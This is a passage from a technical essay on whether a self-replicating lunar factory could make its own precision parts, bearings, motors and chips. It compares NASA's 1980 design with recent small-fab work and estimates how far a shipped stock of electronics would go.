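For the usual short stroke, this comes to about 30. Schaan spent about 50 hours grinding a 25-centimeter mirror. Flat discs are less stable because the upper disc's overhang shifts the pressure, hollowing the upper disc and doming the lower one. Cycling three discs through the top and bottom positions cancels this effect and flattens all of them.

NASA's 1980 factory could have used the same method to make mirrors for its lasers. *Appendix 5F*, the part of the study on making parts, reports a common worry that an automated factory couldn't make laser mirrors accurately enough, and a suggestion that the laser could finish its own mirrors. But it gives the accuracy of laser cutting as about 10 micrometers per centimeter. A mirror for a carbon dioxide laser, which has a wavelength of 10.6 micrometers, has to be accurate to about one micrometer, so grinding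 two discs together with grit would work better.

A long nut can move more accurately than the individual threads of its screw were cut, because it averages out their random errors. Maudslay made a screw about five feet long with 50 threads to the inch, and fitted it with a foot-long nut that engaged 600 threads at once. If each thread were out of place by a random 10 micrometers, the nut's position would be out by 10/√600, or about 0.4 micrometers. A steady stretch along the whole screw would not average out, so the maker would have to measure it and correct for it.

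A circle has the advantage that its divisions must add up to 360 degrees. In the 1770s the instrument maker Jesse Ramsden cut 2,160 teeth around a wheel by running a toothed screw around the rim many times, which evened out the spacing of the teeth. He could then use the wheel to divide the scales of other instruments.

Machinists can also separate an instrument's error from the part's by a method called reversal. Cutting Tool Engineering gives the example of measuring a square, turning it over and measuring it again. Suppose the machine's axes are out of square by 8 micrometers and the square by 3. The first reading is 8 + 3 = 11. Turning the square over changes the sign of its error, so the second reading is 8 − 3 = 5. The average of the two readings, 8, is the machine's error, and half their difference, 3, is the square's. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys many such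 methods, and ASPE's *Reversals and Error Separation* says most need only simple algebra and trigonometry. These methods require the machine to repeat its errors, which it won't do if the workshop warms up between readings.

In 1912 Shaw wrote in *The testing of plane surfaces* that making plates in triplicate was the only way to originate a true plane. A newer method produces flat motion, though not a flat surface directly. Kowalewski, Alrashed and colleagues built a linkage of thirteen rods whose tip moves in a plane when one joint moves on a sphere (*Robots That Generate Planarity Through Geometry*, 2026). Their hand-cut wooden rods had length errors averaging 142 micrometers, but the tip's motion was flat to about 16 micrometers.

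They also found a way to set the rod lengths without measuring them, by checking whether copies of the rods would close into certain polygons. At the start, the flatness error was 39 percent of the length error. One round of corrections cut it to 7.7 percent, and two more only to 7.3, the same quick gain and leveling off as in the error model. However, some of the wooden version's precision came from its joints, which turned on factory-made balls of bearing steel held by neodymium magnets. The linkage is also too flexible for milling and is better suited to measuring. A robotic version's surface scans differed from a laboratory machine's by 7 micrometers on average.

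### A ball bearing from ore to use

The 608, a bearing common in skateboards and small motors, weighs about 12 grams. Seven steel balls, each 4 millimeters across, roll between an inner ring with an 8-millimeter hole and an outer ring 22 millimeters in outside diameter.

The usual bearing steel contains about 1 percent carbon and 1.5 percent chromium. A kilogram of average lunar soil holds enough carbon for one bearing, and chromium is more plentiful. Making the steel pure enough is harder. As the balls roll past, cracks start at hard specks of oxide in the steel, so steelmakers keep its oxygen content to about 15 parts per million or less. On the Moon, they would also have to remove most of the phosphorus and silicon that lunar iron is likely to contain. The Moon's natural vacuum would help draw gas out of the melt, a step that requires vacuum chambers on Earth.

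A mill then rolls the steel and draws it into wire, and a press squeezes short pieces of wire into rough balls. The rings start as pieces of tube. The factory heats the parts to about 850°C, quenches them in oil to harden them, and reheats them to 150–200°C to make them less brittle. A lunar factory short of carbon and hydrogen could quench in molten salt or a blast of gas instead, as long as it recovered the salt or gas.

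Grinding and lapping make the balls round. The balls roll with abrasive between two grooved plates, constantly changing direction. The largest balls carry the most load and wear fastest, so the batch converges on one size, much as the mirror discs converge on a sphere. G10 balls, a good commercial grade, are round to within 0.25 micrometers and have a roughness of about 0.02 micrometers. Machines grind and hone the grooves in the rings to a roughness of around 0.05 micrometers. The hole in the inner ring may be up to 8 micrometers smaller than its nominal size. A cage, often two strips of soft steel riveted together, keeps the balls apart.

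Finally, the bearing needs grease. When the bearing turns, a film of oil from the grease, a few tenths of a micrometer thick, separates the steel surfaces. Rougher surfaces would poke through the film and wear each other away.

The 1980 design has nothing comparable. Its designers planned to cast most parts, and *Appendix 5F* gives an accuracy of 0.1 millimeters for small castings, 400 times the roundness limit for a G10 ball. That figure is for aluminum and similar metals cast in plaster molds. Steel needs molds of heat-resistant cement. The designers expected about a tenth of the parts to need further machining by laser. At the laser's stated accuracy, a 4-millimeter ball would be off by about 4 micrometers, which is still 16 times the limit. Their general list of machine parts includes bushings (simple sleeves) but no ball bearings.

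Crude castings would still work as blanks, because lapping can remove the extra tenth of a millimeter. The lapping machine is little more than two iron plates, a press and a motor. Clean steel, hard abrasive and a suitable lubricant would be much harder for the factory to make. Metzger and colleagues accept heavier parts in their early generations, but while making a part heavier can compensate for weak metal, it can't compensate for a rough ball.

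Shipping bearings is an easy alternative at first. If 1 percent of the 1980 factory's million parts were bearings of this size, they would weigh 120 kilograms, but each new copy of the factory would need another 120 kilograms.

### What changes on the Moon

Dust is abrasive, and much of it is fine enough to enter a bearing. The play between the rings and balls of a 608 bearing is typically 2 to 13 micrometers, so even a tiny grain can scratch the grooves. Stray dust can also ruin a lapped finish if one coarse grain gets in among the fine ones. Precision work would need a sealed room, and robots that had been outside would have to clean themselves before entering.

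In air, an oxide film covers most metals and keeps them from bonding when they touch. In a vacuum, rubbing can wear the film away and it doesn't grow back, so clean metal parts can weld together without heat. *Appendix 5F* suggests cutting parts in oxygen to leave an oxide layer, and making some robot tools from basalt. The oxide would protect a bolt better than a bearing, whose surfaces rub continually.

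Ordinary oils evaporate in a vacuum, so spacecraft use special oils with very low vapor pressure. These require carbon and usually fluorine or hydrogen. Graphite is a poor substitute because it wears quickly without traces of water vapor or other gas to keep it slippery. Molybdenum disulfide works well in a vacuum. Molybdenum is scarce on the Moon, but a coating a micrometer thick uses so little that a gram could cover the working surfaces of about 300 small bearings, not counting waste. The coating eventually wears out, and the factory can't top it up like oil.

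Near the equator, the surface temperature swings by about 250°C between day and night. Over that range, the seat for a 22-millimeter bearing in an aluminum housing would change size by 60 micrometers more than the steel ring inside it, which is several times the bearing's internal play. Designers can use steel housings, or springs that take up the slack. The simplest way to protect the workshop itself is to bury it, because the soil about a meter down stays at a nearly constant temperature. Measuring rooms on Earth need air conditioning to stay that steady.

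Low gravity slows jobs that depend on settling. Makers of abrasives sort fine powders by letting them sink through water. A 5-micrometer grain of aluminum oxide takes about 40 minutes to sink 10 centimeters on Earth and would take about four hours on the Moon. Molten metal also fills thin parts of a mold less readily, and slag and bubbles separate from it more slowly. Spinning the container solves both problems but requires another machine with bearings. On an asteroid, spinning would be essential. Low gravity does help with measurement in one way, since a long straightedge sags only a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth.

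### Other kinds of bearing

The easiest substitute for a ball bearing is a plain bearing, a shaft turning in a sleeve. The gap is typically about a thousandth of the shaft's diameter, so an 8-millimeter shaft needs a gap of around 8 micrometers, which a decent lathe and some lapping can achieve. However, with a 50-newton load and no lubricant, the same shaft would lose about 0.03 newton-meters of torque to friction, roughly a hundred times as much as with ball bearings. That is acceptable for a slow excavator wheel with plenty of gearing, but not for a fast grinding spindle.

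Gas bearings support a shaft on a film of gas a few micrometers thick. They run smoothly and suit spindles and measuring machines, but they need clean gas, accurate surfaces and an enclosure to keep the gas from escaping. Magnetic bearings need no lubricant and avoid contact wear. Most need sensors and electronics to hold the shaft steady, so they replace imported lubricant with imported electronics.

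Flexures bend instead of sliding. They suit valves and instruments but can't support a wheel that turns continuously. Kowalewski and colleagues used them in a version of their linkage that is a tenth of a millimeter long.

Ceramic balls don't weld to steel. The usual material, silicon nitride, is 40 percent nitrogen by weight, but the seven balls in a 608 bearing would need only the nitrogen in about 4 kilograms of soil. Making them requires a very hot furnace, often with high-pressure gas, and diamond abrasive for finishing. A young industry would probably use plain bearings wherever it could and save its imported ball bearings for fast or heavily loaded shafts.

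### The instruments a seed should carry

Whitworth's most sensitive measuring machine used no electronics. According to Research Press, turning its wheel by one of 250 divisions produced a movement of a millionth of an inch, or 25 nanometers, through gearing and a fine screw. That movement was enough to determine whether a small metal piece stayed suspended between two flat faces or fell. The machine compared an object with a bar of known length, so it needed the standard bars that IMechE's *Objects of Engineering* describes.

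Gauge blocks have now replaced those bars. The Swedish engineer Carl Edward Johansson made steel blocks accurate to two parts in a million, and so flat that they stick together when pressed. Wonders of World Engineering explains that the length of a stack equals the sum of its blocks, so a small set can make thousands of lengths.

The masses below are estimates from dimensions, except for the linkages, which Kowalewski and colleagues weighed.

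| Item | Mass |
|---|---|
| Three iron surface plates, 15 × 10 cm | Up to 12 kg |
| 87 steel gauge blocks | 1.7 kg |
| Glass optical flat, 10 cm across | 0.35 kg |
| Flat-motion linkage with a 10 cm range | 0.09 kg |
| Flat-motion linkage with a 1 m range | 4.9 kg |
| Length comparator the size of Whitworth's 1871 machine | About 60 kg |

The comparator's mass is an estimate based on iron filling a tenth of its volume. The total is about 80 kilograms. Adding a microscope, thermometers, and instruments for measuring roundness, hardness and surface finish might bring it to 200 kilograms. That is 0.2 percent of a 100-ton seed, so a spare set would be well worth the launch mass.

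The factory could make new flat plates and squares if it lost the originals. It could not recover Earth's standard of length by rubbing plates together, but it might not need that standard. If every machine used a millimeter that was 0.1 percent too long, locally made parts would still fit one another. They might not fit imported parts, because an 8-millimeter shaft would be 8 micrometers too thick, which is the entire tolerance on the hole in a 608 bearing.

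### Motors

A machine tool also needs something to drive it. Ellery argues in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that lathes, mills, drills, pumps and 3D printers are all arrangements of motors, so a system that could make motors could make most other machines. This leaves out bearings and cutting tools, but few factory machines would run without motors.

Motors also show the limits of printing. One of Ellery's early designs, driven by wires that shrink when heated, jammed because the coarse printed layers caused too much friction. A metal version turned, but only about once a second. His group then moved to ordinary electric motors, and *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors* (2025) describes one with a printed frame, shaft, bearings, rotor and magnets. The group cut copper foil into ribbons for the coils. The motor reached 700 revolutions per minute but produced much less torque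 than a commercial motor of similar size.

The coils were the main weakness. A motor's torque is proportional to the number of turns of wire, and the foil was so bulky and fragile that only 17 turns fitted on each pole. An earlier rotor had 95 turns of normal wire. Plastic filament filled with copper did worse and developed hot spots at 3.4 volts. When the group used normal wire with the printed rotor and magnets, the motor reached 54 percent of a commercial motor's speed. So a lunar factory should probably draw wire through dies and wind it by machine, as factories do on Earth.

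At MIT, Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García (2026) made all the parts of a motor from five materials on one modified printer. They report in *Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi Material Extrusion* that the parts were easy to assemble and that only the magnets needed treatment after printing. But the motor moves back and forth by at most 0.318 millimeters, so it could not drive a lathe, though it might work a small valve.

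Both motors also contain materials that would be hard to get on the Moon. Ellery's printed magnets are 30 percent neodymium, though in an earlier paper he had called it unrealistic to make strong rare-earth magnets from lunar material and favored a motor with electromagnets in both the fixed and the moving parts. His group has since built one with a printed plastic-and-iron core and used it to close a hinged panel. A lunar version could use a sheet-steel core and aluminum wire, which needs about 60 percent more cross-sectional area than copper wire to carry current equally well.

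The 1980 design insulates its motor wire with basalt fiber, which would take up more space than enamel. If the fiber is 0.1 millimeters thick on wire 0.3 millimeters wide, metal fills only 36 percent of the coil's cross-section, compared with 78 percent for a typical enamel coating of 0.02 millimeters. The motor would therefore fit fewer than half as many turns in the same space as one with enameled wire.

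Ellery's motor with two sets of electromagnets has another weakness in a vacuum. Current reaches its rotor through sliding contacts called brushes, usually made of carbon, which wears quickly without air. An induction motor needs neither brushes nor permanent magnets. Its rotor is a stack of steel sheets with aluminum bars cast through it, and a changing magnetic field from the surrounding coils turns it. The induction motor is probably the best match for lunar materials, but it needs alternating current, and solar panels produce direct current. A brushed motor in a sealed, gas-filled room could run on the direct current and drive a generator that produces alternating current, but all the motors on that supply would run at about the same speed. Varying each motor's speed separately normally takes semiconductor switches, and the brushless motors in the IPEx excavator's wheels need such switches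 to run at all.

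## Could chips be made off Earth?

Solar cells work with silicon that is 99.999 percent pure, but makers of motor switches and other chips usually want at least 99.9999999 percent, or no more than one foreign atom in a billion. They control how a chip conducts by adding foreign atoms, sometimes fewer than one per ten million silicon atoms, so stray ones would spoil the result.

### From rock to a working chip

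Refiners on Earth heat quartz with carbon to get silicon that is about 98 percent pure. They react it with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid they can distill repeatedly. The purified vapor then breaks down on hot rods, slowly depositing almost perfectly pure silicon.

Next, operators turn this silicon into a single crystal. They melt it in a quartz crucible at a little over 1,400°C, dip in a small seed crystal, and slowly pull the seed upward while rotating it. The molten silicon corrodes the crucible, which lasts for only one or a few crystals. Diamond-coated wire slices the crystal into wafers, and machines polish them smooth to a fraction of a nanometer.

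The wafer then goes through a cycle that builds the circuit one layer at a time:

1. A furnace grows a skin of insulating oxide on the wafer, or another machine deposits a thin film.
2. A spinner coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive plastic.
3. An exposure machine projects a pattern onto the photoresist.
4. A developer dissolves the exposed areas.
5. Acid or an electrically charged gas etches the layer underneath wherever the photoresist has gone.
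6. Solvents and acids remove the remaining photoresist and clean the wafer.
7. A furnace adds boron or phosphorus to the silicon through the openings in the oxide. An ion implanter, which fires charged atoms at the wafer, can do this job before the photoresist comes off.

Some layers skip some of the steps. A simple chip has five to ten patterned layers, while an advanced one has dozens and takes many hundreds of steps. The last layers are metal wiring.

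| Stage | Main equipment | What it uses up | Hardest to supply off Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refining | Reactors, distillation columns | Hydrogen, chlorine | Very clean, leakproof plumbing |
| Crystals and wafers | Furnace, crystal puller, saw | Crucibles, argon, diamond wire | Pure quartz, diamond |
| Coating and developing | Spinner, hot plate | Photoresist, solvents | Specialized carbon compounds |
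| Exposure | Light source, optics, moving stage | Lamps, pattern masks | Optics and stage |
| Etching and cleaning | Acid baths, gas chambers, pumps | Fluorine, chlorine, acids, pure water | Reagents; pumps and seals that resist them |
| Doping | Furnace or ion implanter | Boron, phosphorus | Boron, high-voltage parts |
| Wiring | Metal evaporator | Aluminum | Vacuum pumps, except on the Moon |

A large modern plant uses several tons of ultrapure water for each 300-millimeter wafer. NASA's 1980 factory had about 700 kilograms of water, so it would have needed to purify and reuse its whole stock several times per wafer. Quartz is also rare on the Moon, so the factory would have had to make its crucibles from silica it had purified.

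### Tons of equipment and grams of chips

Freitas and Merkle estimated that a chip-making machine could produce its own weight in chips in 24 days. They multiplied one minute per chip by 35,000, their ratio of the machine's weight (several tons) to the weight of the chips inside it (several ounces). This calculation works only if each chip weighs several ounces. A bare chip a centimeter square weighs about 0.18 grams, so at one a minute a 3.5-ton machine would need about 37 years to produce its own weight.

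The slip matters less than it seems because an industry needs a certain number of chips, not a certain weight of them. Suppose each 100-ton factory contains 500 machines with 50 chips apiece. The chipmaking machine could make those 25,000 chips in 17 days, enough to supply 21 new factories a year. If the number of factories doubled every year, one chip plant could keep up through the first five doublings, leaving aside spares and rejects. By then there would be 32 factories weighing 3,200 tons, and even a 100-ton chip plant would add only about 3 percent to that.

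Metzger and colleagues rely on the same economy of scale: they would put the machines that print chip patterns in a single lunar laboratory and carry the chips to other sites. But sharing the plant does not reduce its mass, so the seed must either bring it from Earth or import chips until it can build one. The industry also has to make the plant's replacement parts, and if the only plant breaks down, growth stops everywhere once the stock of chips runs out.

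### Seven tons and 20 kilowatts

The 1980 study allowed 7 tons and perhaps 20 kilowatts for making electronics. Its appendix on parts, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, attributes both figures to a personal communication and doesn't list the machines.

A current leading-edge chip plant is far heavier than NASA's whole seed. Just one of its newest exposure machines outweighs the seed, at more than 150 metric tons, and Converge Digest reports that Intel's first one was shipped in more than 250 crates. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus put more than 200 machines into its pilot line in 2025, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*. If they averaged 10 tons, which is only a guess, the line would weigh over 2,000 tons, not counting the building, the water plant or the gas supply.

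The exposure machines are so heavy because of the light they use. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly:

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process, from about 0.3 at best to 0.8 in older plants. With an aperture of 0.5 and a k of 0.75, a mercury lamp's 436-nanometer light gives a smallest feature of 0.65 micrometers, and glass lenses can focus that light. For finer patterns, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) describes a move from 193-nanometer light to 13.5-nanometer light, which cut the smallest feature from more than 30 nanometers to 13. Glass and air both absorb light at 13.5 nanometers, so these machines use extremely accurate mirrors in a vacuum and make their light by firing lasers at droplets of tin.

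Older plants are far simpler but still large. Tohoku University runs a shared laboratory in a former production line for power transistors, with a 0.65-micrometer exposure machine and 4-inch wafers. Its main clean room covers 1,800 square meters, so NASA's 7 tons spread over that floor would be less than 4 kilograms per square meter. Tohoku University's *1F Cleanroom*, the equipment list for another of its clean rooms, has more than 35 entries. Such laboratories keep many alternative tools for researchers, and a lunar plant that made one kind of chip could omit most of these alternatives.

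Power is another problem for the 1980 figures. The American company Nanotronics sells a small modular plant for making power-switching chips. 3DTested's *Nanotronics promises modular, shippable chip fab facilities* puts the plant's demand at 2.7 megawatts, which is 135 times NASA's allowance and more than the nominal power of the entire 1980 factory. Chip plants normally use much of their power to move and condition clean-room air, so a design that needed no clean room might come much closer to NASA's allowance.

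### A chip plant made of cabinets

Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues (2016) describe Minimal Fab, a Japanese design for a chip production line made of narrow cabinets that each do one job on a wafer 12.5 millimeters across. A sealed carrier moves the wafer between cabinets, so only the small spaces the wafer passes through have to be clean. Each cabinet is 29 centimeters wide, 45 centimeters deep and 1.44 meters high.

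A full line takes twenty-odd cabinets, according to ARC Watching's *ミニマルファブによるチップレット開発が進むか* (2023). More than 30 types are on sale and about 20 more are in development, at a reference price of 1.2 billion yen for a system (SII's *『先進設備・システム』公開用概要書*). Thirty cabinets would take up 4 square meters of floor. They would fit within NASA's 7 tons if each weighed less than 233 kilograms, which is plausible for their size. NEDO, the Japanese agency that funds industrial technology, puts their average consumption at about 150 watts each, or 4.5 kilowatts for thirty. The 1980 allowance is therefore reasonable for a very small line, although no such line was on sale then.

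The line can make working chips of limited complexity. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) reported a chip of about 1,000 transistors, intended for spacecraft. One of the space agency's circuit engineers ran the automated equipment. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* describes a similar chip from 2021 whose roughly 1,000 transistors all worked after packaging. *Fabrication of minimal Open PDK and Application to OPamp*, by Hamamoto, Ura and colleagues, reports a working circuit of about 1,000 logic gates, each of which takes several transistors. This circuit is close in complexity to the first microprocessors of the early 1970s.

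The half-inch wafer system can draw patterns fine enough for much more complex circuits than it has made. Its projector has a resolution limit of about 500 nanometers, according to the trade magazine Nanoindustry, and commercial plants with that resolution were making chips with millions of transistors in the 1990s. This suggests that consistency is now a bigger obstacle than optics. In 2025, Nakamichi, Hongoh and colleagues were still working to spread the doping liquid evenly across these small wafers (*In-plane Homogenization of Sheet Resistance of MOSFETs on a wafer*).

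The system is also slower than its inventor's figure suggests. Nanoindustry quotes the inventor, Shiro Hara, as saying that it can process about 10,000 wafers a week, or one a minute. But *Development of Thermal Processing Tool for Minimal Fab* (Suzuki, 2017) gives an example of an oxidation cycle that takes an hour, so a line with one furnace could put only 168 wafers a week through that step. At eight small control chips per wafer, the line would still make about 70,000 chips a year if every chip worked and each wafer needed the furnace only once, enough to equip nearly three of the imagined factories.

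The cabinets contain only part of the supply chain. A laser cuts the small wafers from ordinary large ones, so the silicon must already be refined and the crystal grown elsewhere. The line also takes nitrogen and compressed air from outside, and AIST, the government institute that invented the system, lists a commercial photoresist and developer among its materials. Suzuki also reports that some components were not yet small enough, which made the more crowded cabinets hard to maintain. A 7-ton line could therefore be practical to ship but still very far from something a lunar industry could copy.

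The quantities are tiny, however. A photoresist film a micrometer thick on one of these wafers weighs about 0.13 milligrams. Even if the spinner flung off 99 percent of the liquid and every wafer had ten layers, the line would need only about a kilogram of photoresist a year. The difficulty is synthesizing the right molecules and purifying them enough, rather than finding the carbon.

### Electron beams and home workshops

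An electron beam can draw a pattern directly, without a mask or large optics. It has to expose the wafer spot by spot, and the time this takes is:

time = dose × area ÷ beam current

A typical dose is 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter. If the pattern fills a quarter of a square centimeter, a fine beam of 1 nanoamp takes about seven hours per layer. A coarser beam of 100 nanoamps takes about four minutes, which would be acceptable for control chips with features of about half a micrometer. The method is far too slow for large wafers, since a fine beam would take about 200 days to draw one layer on a 300-millimeter wafer. By comparison, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) describes an optical machine that exposes 175 wafers an hour. Machines with hundreds of thousands of beams are much faster than a single beam but also much harder to build.

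Hara's group has been developing an electron-beam lithography cabinet, based on a scanning electron microscope, with a resolution of 100 nanometers. Using electron beams removes optics from the supply chain, but the process still needs a resist, usually a plastic one, and the chemistry that goes with it.

Sam Zeloof showed how little equipment a simple chip requires. In 2021 he finished a chip with 100 transistors in a family garage in New Jersey, using secondhand and homemade tools. He used surplus wafers that a commercial plant had already coated with the most delicate layers. He has since founded a company with the chip designer Jim Keller (TechNews, *不做晶片、改「量產晶圓廠」，Jim Keller 的 Fab2 要顛覆台積電式製造模式*, 2026). The company, now called Fab2, aims to mass-produce small chip plants (Chang, *Jim Keller startup Fab2 targets small-fab mass production*, 2026). Closure would require a factory that makes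 chip plants, but Fab2's is still a plan, and it would buy its parts from the rest of the world economy.

Another American company, InchFab, has small modular machines for etching, deposition, doping and patterning. InchFab says a full set fits inside a hood with filtered air. TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done* describes the system as suited to low volumes and specialized products, and notes that advanced chips still depend on better patterning.

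### Thin films and vacuum tubes

Ellery rejects printed electronics in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, even though they seem suited to a factory full of 3D printers. Ellery's objections are that plastic transistors are unstable and perform modestly, and that the chemicals in them, such as pentacene and chloroform, would be hard to make on the Moon. Transistors made from thin films of metal oxide work better. In 2021, engineers at Arm and PragmatIC unveiled PlasticARM, a flexible 32-bit processor that uses them and has about 18,000 gates. It ran at up to 29 kilohertz, which is thousands of times slower than an ordinary microcontroller but fast enough to monitor a temperature or open a valve. Its transistors contain indium, gallium and zinc, all scarce in lunar soil, and the manufacturers patterned them with photoresist.

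Ellery also rules out a conventional chip plant, which he says would cost around $10 billion and use about 30 different physical and chemical processes. He proposes vacuum tubes instead. In a tube, a hot filament gives off electrons, and the voltage on a metal grid controls how many reach a plate. Tubes need glass or ceramic, nickel and a tungsten filament, but no ultrapure silicon, and they resist radiation well. The nickel and tungsten would have to come from asteroid metal, some of which may survive in lunar craters.

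Ellery would replace general-purpose computers with small analog circuits that imitate nerve cells, to keep the number of vacuum tubes down. His group put a two-neuron circuit on a desktop robot, which steered around obstacles. The test suggests that a simple circuit can handle a simple job. It did not involve tubes made from lunar materials, and it did not show whether such circuits can handle other kinds of jobs, such as choosing which of several failed machines to repair first.

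Ellery cites a BBC transmitter tube that ran for 232,592 hours, more than 26 years, as evidence of reliability. Even if that were the average life, a controller with 2,000 tubes would lose one about every five days. Tube computers are also heavy. ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, weighed nearly 30 tons and drew 150 kilowatts. Tubes could drive motors, radios and simple controls, but a few dozen computers the size of ENIAC would weigh ten times as much as the 1980 seed.

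### Where vacuum and low gravity help

NASA's team thought the vacuum of space would suit chipmaking. In a vacuum, metal vapor travels straight to the wafer, electron beams and ion implanters don't need the pumps they require on Earth, and dust doesn't drift. The team also expected the vacuum to help purify silicon and pull crystals. But it admitted that it was unclear how lunar silicon would become crystals of the pure element, which leaves the first and perhaps hardest stage of chipmaking unsolved.

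The team judged ordinary photoresist and wet etching impractical with lunar materials, and proposed using beams for nearly every step. Ion implanters would dope the silicon, lasers would repair the crystal damage, and a beam of argon ions would etch the silicon at 10 to 300 nanometers a minute, removing a layer one micrometer thick in 3 to 100 minutes. For circuit boards, the team suggested slabs of basalt coated with aluminum. These ideas use few scarce materials, but the beam machines need high-voltage supplies, magnets and precise controls, some of which contain chips.

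Other steps gain nothing from a vacuum. Photoresist and cleaning water would boil away, and a furnace that grows oxide needs oxygen, so the factory would still have to build sealed, pressurized chambers. Warm plastics, lubricants and fresh welds also contaminate the vacuum around a busy machine by giving off vapor that settles on cold surfaces. On the Moon, rovers and landers would kick up dust as well.

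Low gravity mainly helps with making crystals. In a method called float-zone refining, a coil melts a narrow band of a silicon rod and moves along it, sweeping impurities toward one end. Surface tension holds the molten band in place, so the method needs no crucible, which could contaminate the silicon. Weaker gravity would allow a taller molten band and reduce the currents that carry impurities around in the melt.

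Experiments in orbit have so far dealt with materials, not finished chips. In the 1990s, NASA's Wake Shield Facility, a steel disc that swept aside the thin gas ahead of it, grew films of gallium arsenide in the cleaner vacuum behind it. Space Forge, a Welsh company, launched a satellite with a small furnace in June 2025 and reported around the end of the year that it had produced plasma, a hot electrically charged gas, at about 1,000°C. The company wants to grow high-quality crystals in orbit and bring them back to factories on Earth. Rapidus's leaders have talked about chip plants beyond Earth (Jacobs, 2026, *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*), but the company's first plant, in Hokkaido, is still preparing for mass production.

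### Running a motor and running an AI model

Most factory machines need very little computing. A motor controller that updates 10,000 times a second and runs 100 simple instructions per update must run a million instructions a second. Intel's 8051, a controller chip from 1980, could run that many, and valves and heaters need far less. The computer that guided Apollo to the Moon used about 2,800 chips with two logic gates each. Six chips like Minimal Fab's 1,000-gate circuit would hold as many gates, though not the computer's memory. The transistors that switch a motor's current can be even larger and cruder.

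A capable AI model is a different matter. Take a model with a trillion parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behavior, and suppose it uses 40 billion of them to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. This is about the size of the leading open-weight models of 2025. Each parameter used takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 50 tokens a second would require:

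40 billion × 2 × 50 = 4 trillion operations per second

At one byte per parameter, the model also fills a trillion bytes of memory. The table estimates what one copy would need with each of three generations of chips, assuming the work divides perfectly among the chips.

| | 1975–76 | 1993 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | MOS 6502 | Intel Pentium | Nvidia H100 |
| Operations per second | About 13,000 | 66 million | 2,000 trillion |
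| Processors needed | 300 million | 61,000 | 13 |
| Power for the processors | 75 megawatts | 1 megawatt | 9 kilowatts |
| Separate memory chips | 490 million | 480,000 | None |

The H100 is no longer the fastest chip. Holding the model in memory takes 13 of them, because each has only 80 billion bytes in its package, but a small fraction of one could do the arithmetic. Together, the 13 chips could serve hundreds of users at once. Their silicon weighs about 30 grams in total.

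The table understates what 1993 technology could do, because the Pentium was a general-purpose processor and engineers could design a chip of that era that did only this arithmetic. A unit that multiplies and adds 8-bit numbers takes about 3,500 transistors, so a chip with the Pentium's 3.1 million could hold nearly 900 of them. At 50 megahertz, about 45 such chips would be enough. The memory requirement is much harder to reduce. Running the model more slowly would require fewer processors but just as much memory, and a plant making one memory chip a minute would take 11 months to produce the 480,000 needed, even with no rejects.

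Large chips are also more likely to have defects. If defects occur at random with a density of D per square centimeter, the share of chips of area A with no defects is e^(−A × D). At one defect per square centimeter, about 90 percent of control chips measuring 0.1 square centimeters would have none, compared with only about 3 in 10,000 H100s, which measure 8.14 square centimeters. Manufacturers salvage many defective large chips by switching off the damaged sections, but they still need a far cleaner process than makers of control chips do.

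Minimal Fab's demonstrated chips have far too few transistors for the job. With 1,000 transistors per chip and at least one transistor per bit, storing the trillion-byte model would take 8 billion chips, or about 15,000 years of production at one a minute. A model with 30 billion parameters would fit in about 14,000 memory chips of the 1993 type, which a plant could make in ten days at the same rate. But each of those chips has more than 16 million memory cells, so the plant would have to get 16,000 times as many transistors working on one chip as Minimal Fab did for JAXA.

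## How far would a shipped stock of electronics go?

An industry that couldn't make chips could bring a supply from Earth. Kokh (1990), in *To Survive, Prinzton Must Earn More in Exports than it Pays*, proposed that Earth send a lunar settlement light, complex packages full of electronics, which the settlers would fit into heavy, simple parts made on the Moon. Kokh's settlement would keep trading with Earth. If deliveries stopped, the stock on hand would limit how large the industry could grow and how long it could run.

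### The limit on growth

Suppose an industry has a stock S of imported electronics, which make up a fraction v of the mass of everything it builds. Each ton of machinery uses v tons of the stock, so the stock runs out when the industry reaches:

Largest mass = S ÷ v

Metzger and colleagues list the electronics in each machine of their model's first equipment set. These add up to 390 kilograms out of about 7.7 tons, which gives a v of 5 percent. The share ranges from 2 percent in the metal refinery to 21 percent in an excavator. The true total may be higher, because *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2013), the printed journal version of the paper, lists no electronics for the two-ton power station, which has to condition and distribute all the power.

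If electronics make up 5 percent of the industry's mass, 10 tons of them would support about 200 tons of industry, a size that one set would reach in fewer than five doublings. The table shows how far the stock would go if the industry began making most of its own electronics. The 90 and 99 percent rows match Metzger's targets for the third and fifth generations.

| Electronics made locally | Imported share of total mass | Largest industry from a 10-ton stock | Doublings from one set | Stock needed for a million tons |
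|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 200 tons | 4.7 | 50,000 tons |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2,000 tons | 8.0 | 5,000 tons |
| 99% | 0.05% | 20,000 tons | 11.3 | 500 tons |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 200,000 tons | 14.6 | 50 tons |

Each tenfold cut in the imported share, or tenfold increase in the stock, allows only about 3.3 more doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10. At one doubling per working year, the pace NASA's team planned for in 1980, either change would delay the limit by little more than three working years.

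The shortage would also develop quickly. Each doubling uses about as many electronics as all the growth before it, so about half the stock would still be left one doubling before it ran out.

Measuring industry in tons can overstate how much a stock of electronics would support. Metzger's second-generation machines weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals but need the same electronics, so the imported share of their mass falls to 2 percent. Ten tons of electronics would support nearly 480 tons of industry, but that is still only about 25 sets of machines.

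Slower growth, Metzger's remedy for missed electronics targets, would not raise the limit either. Slowing down works in the model because shipments keep arriving. With a fixed stock, the industry would reach the same limit later, or reach a lower one because parts would wear out in the meantime.

### An industry that stops growing

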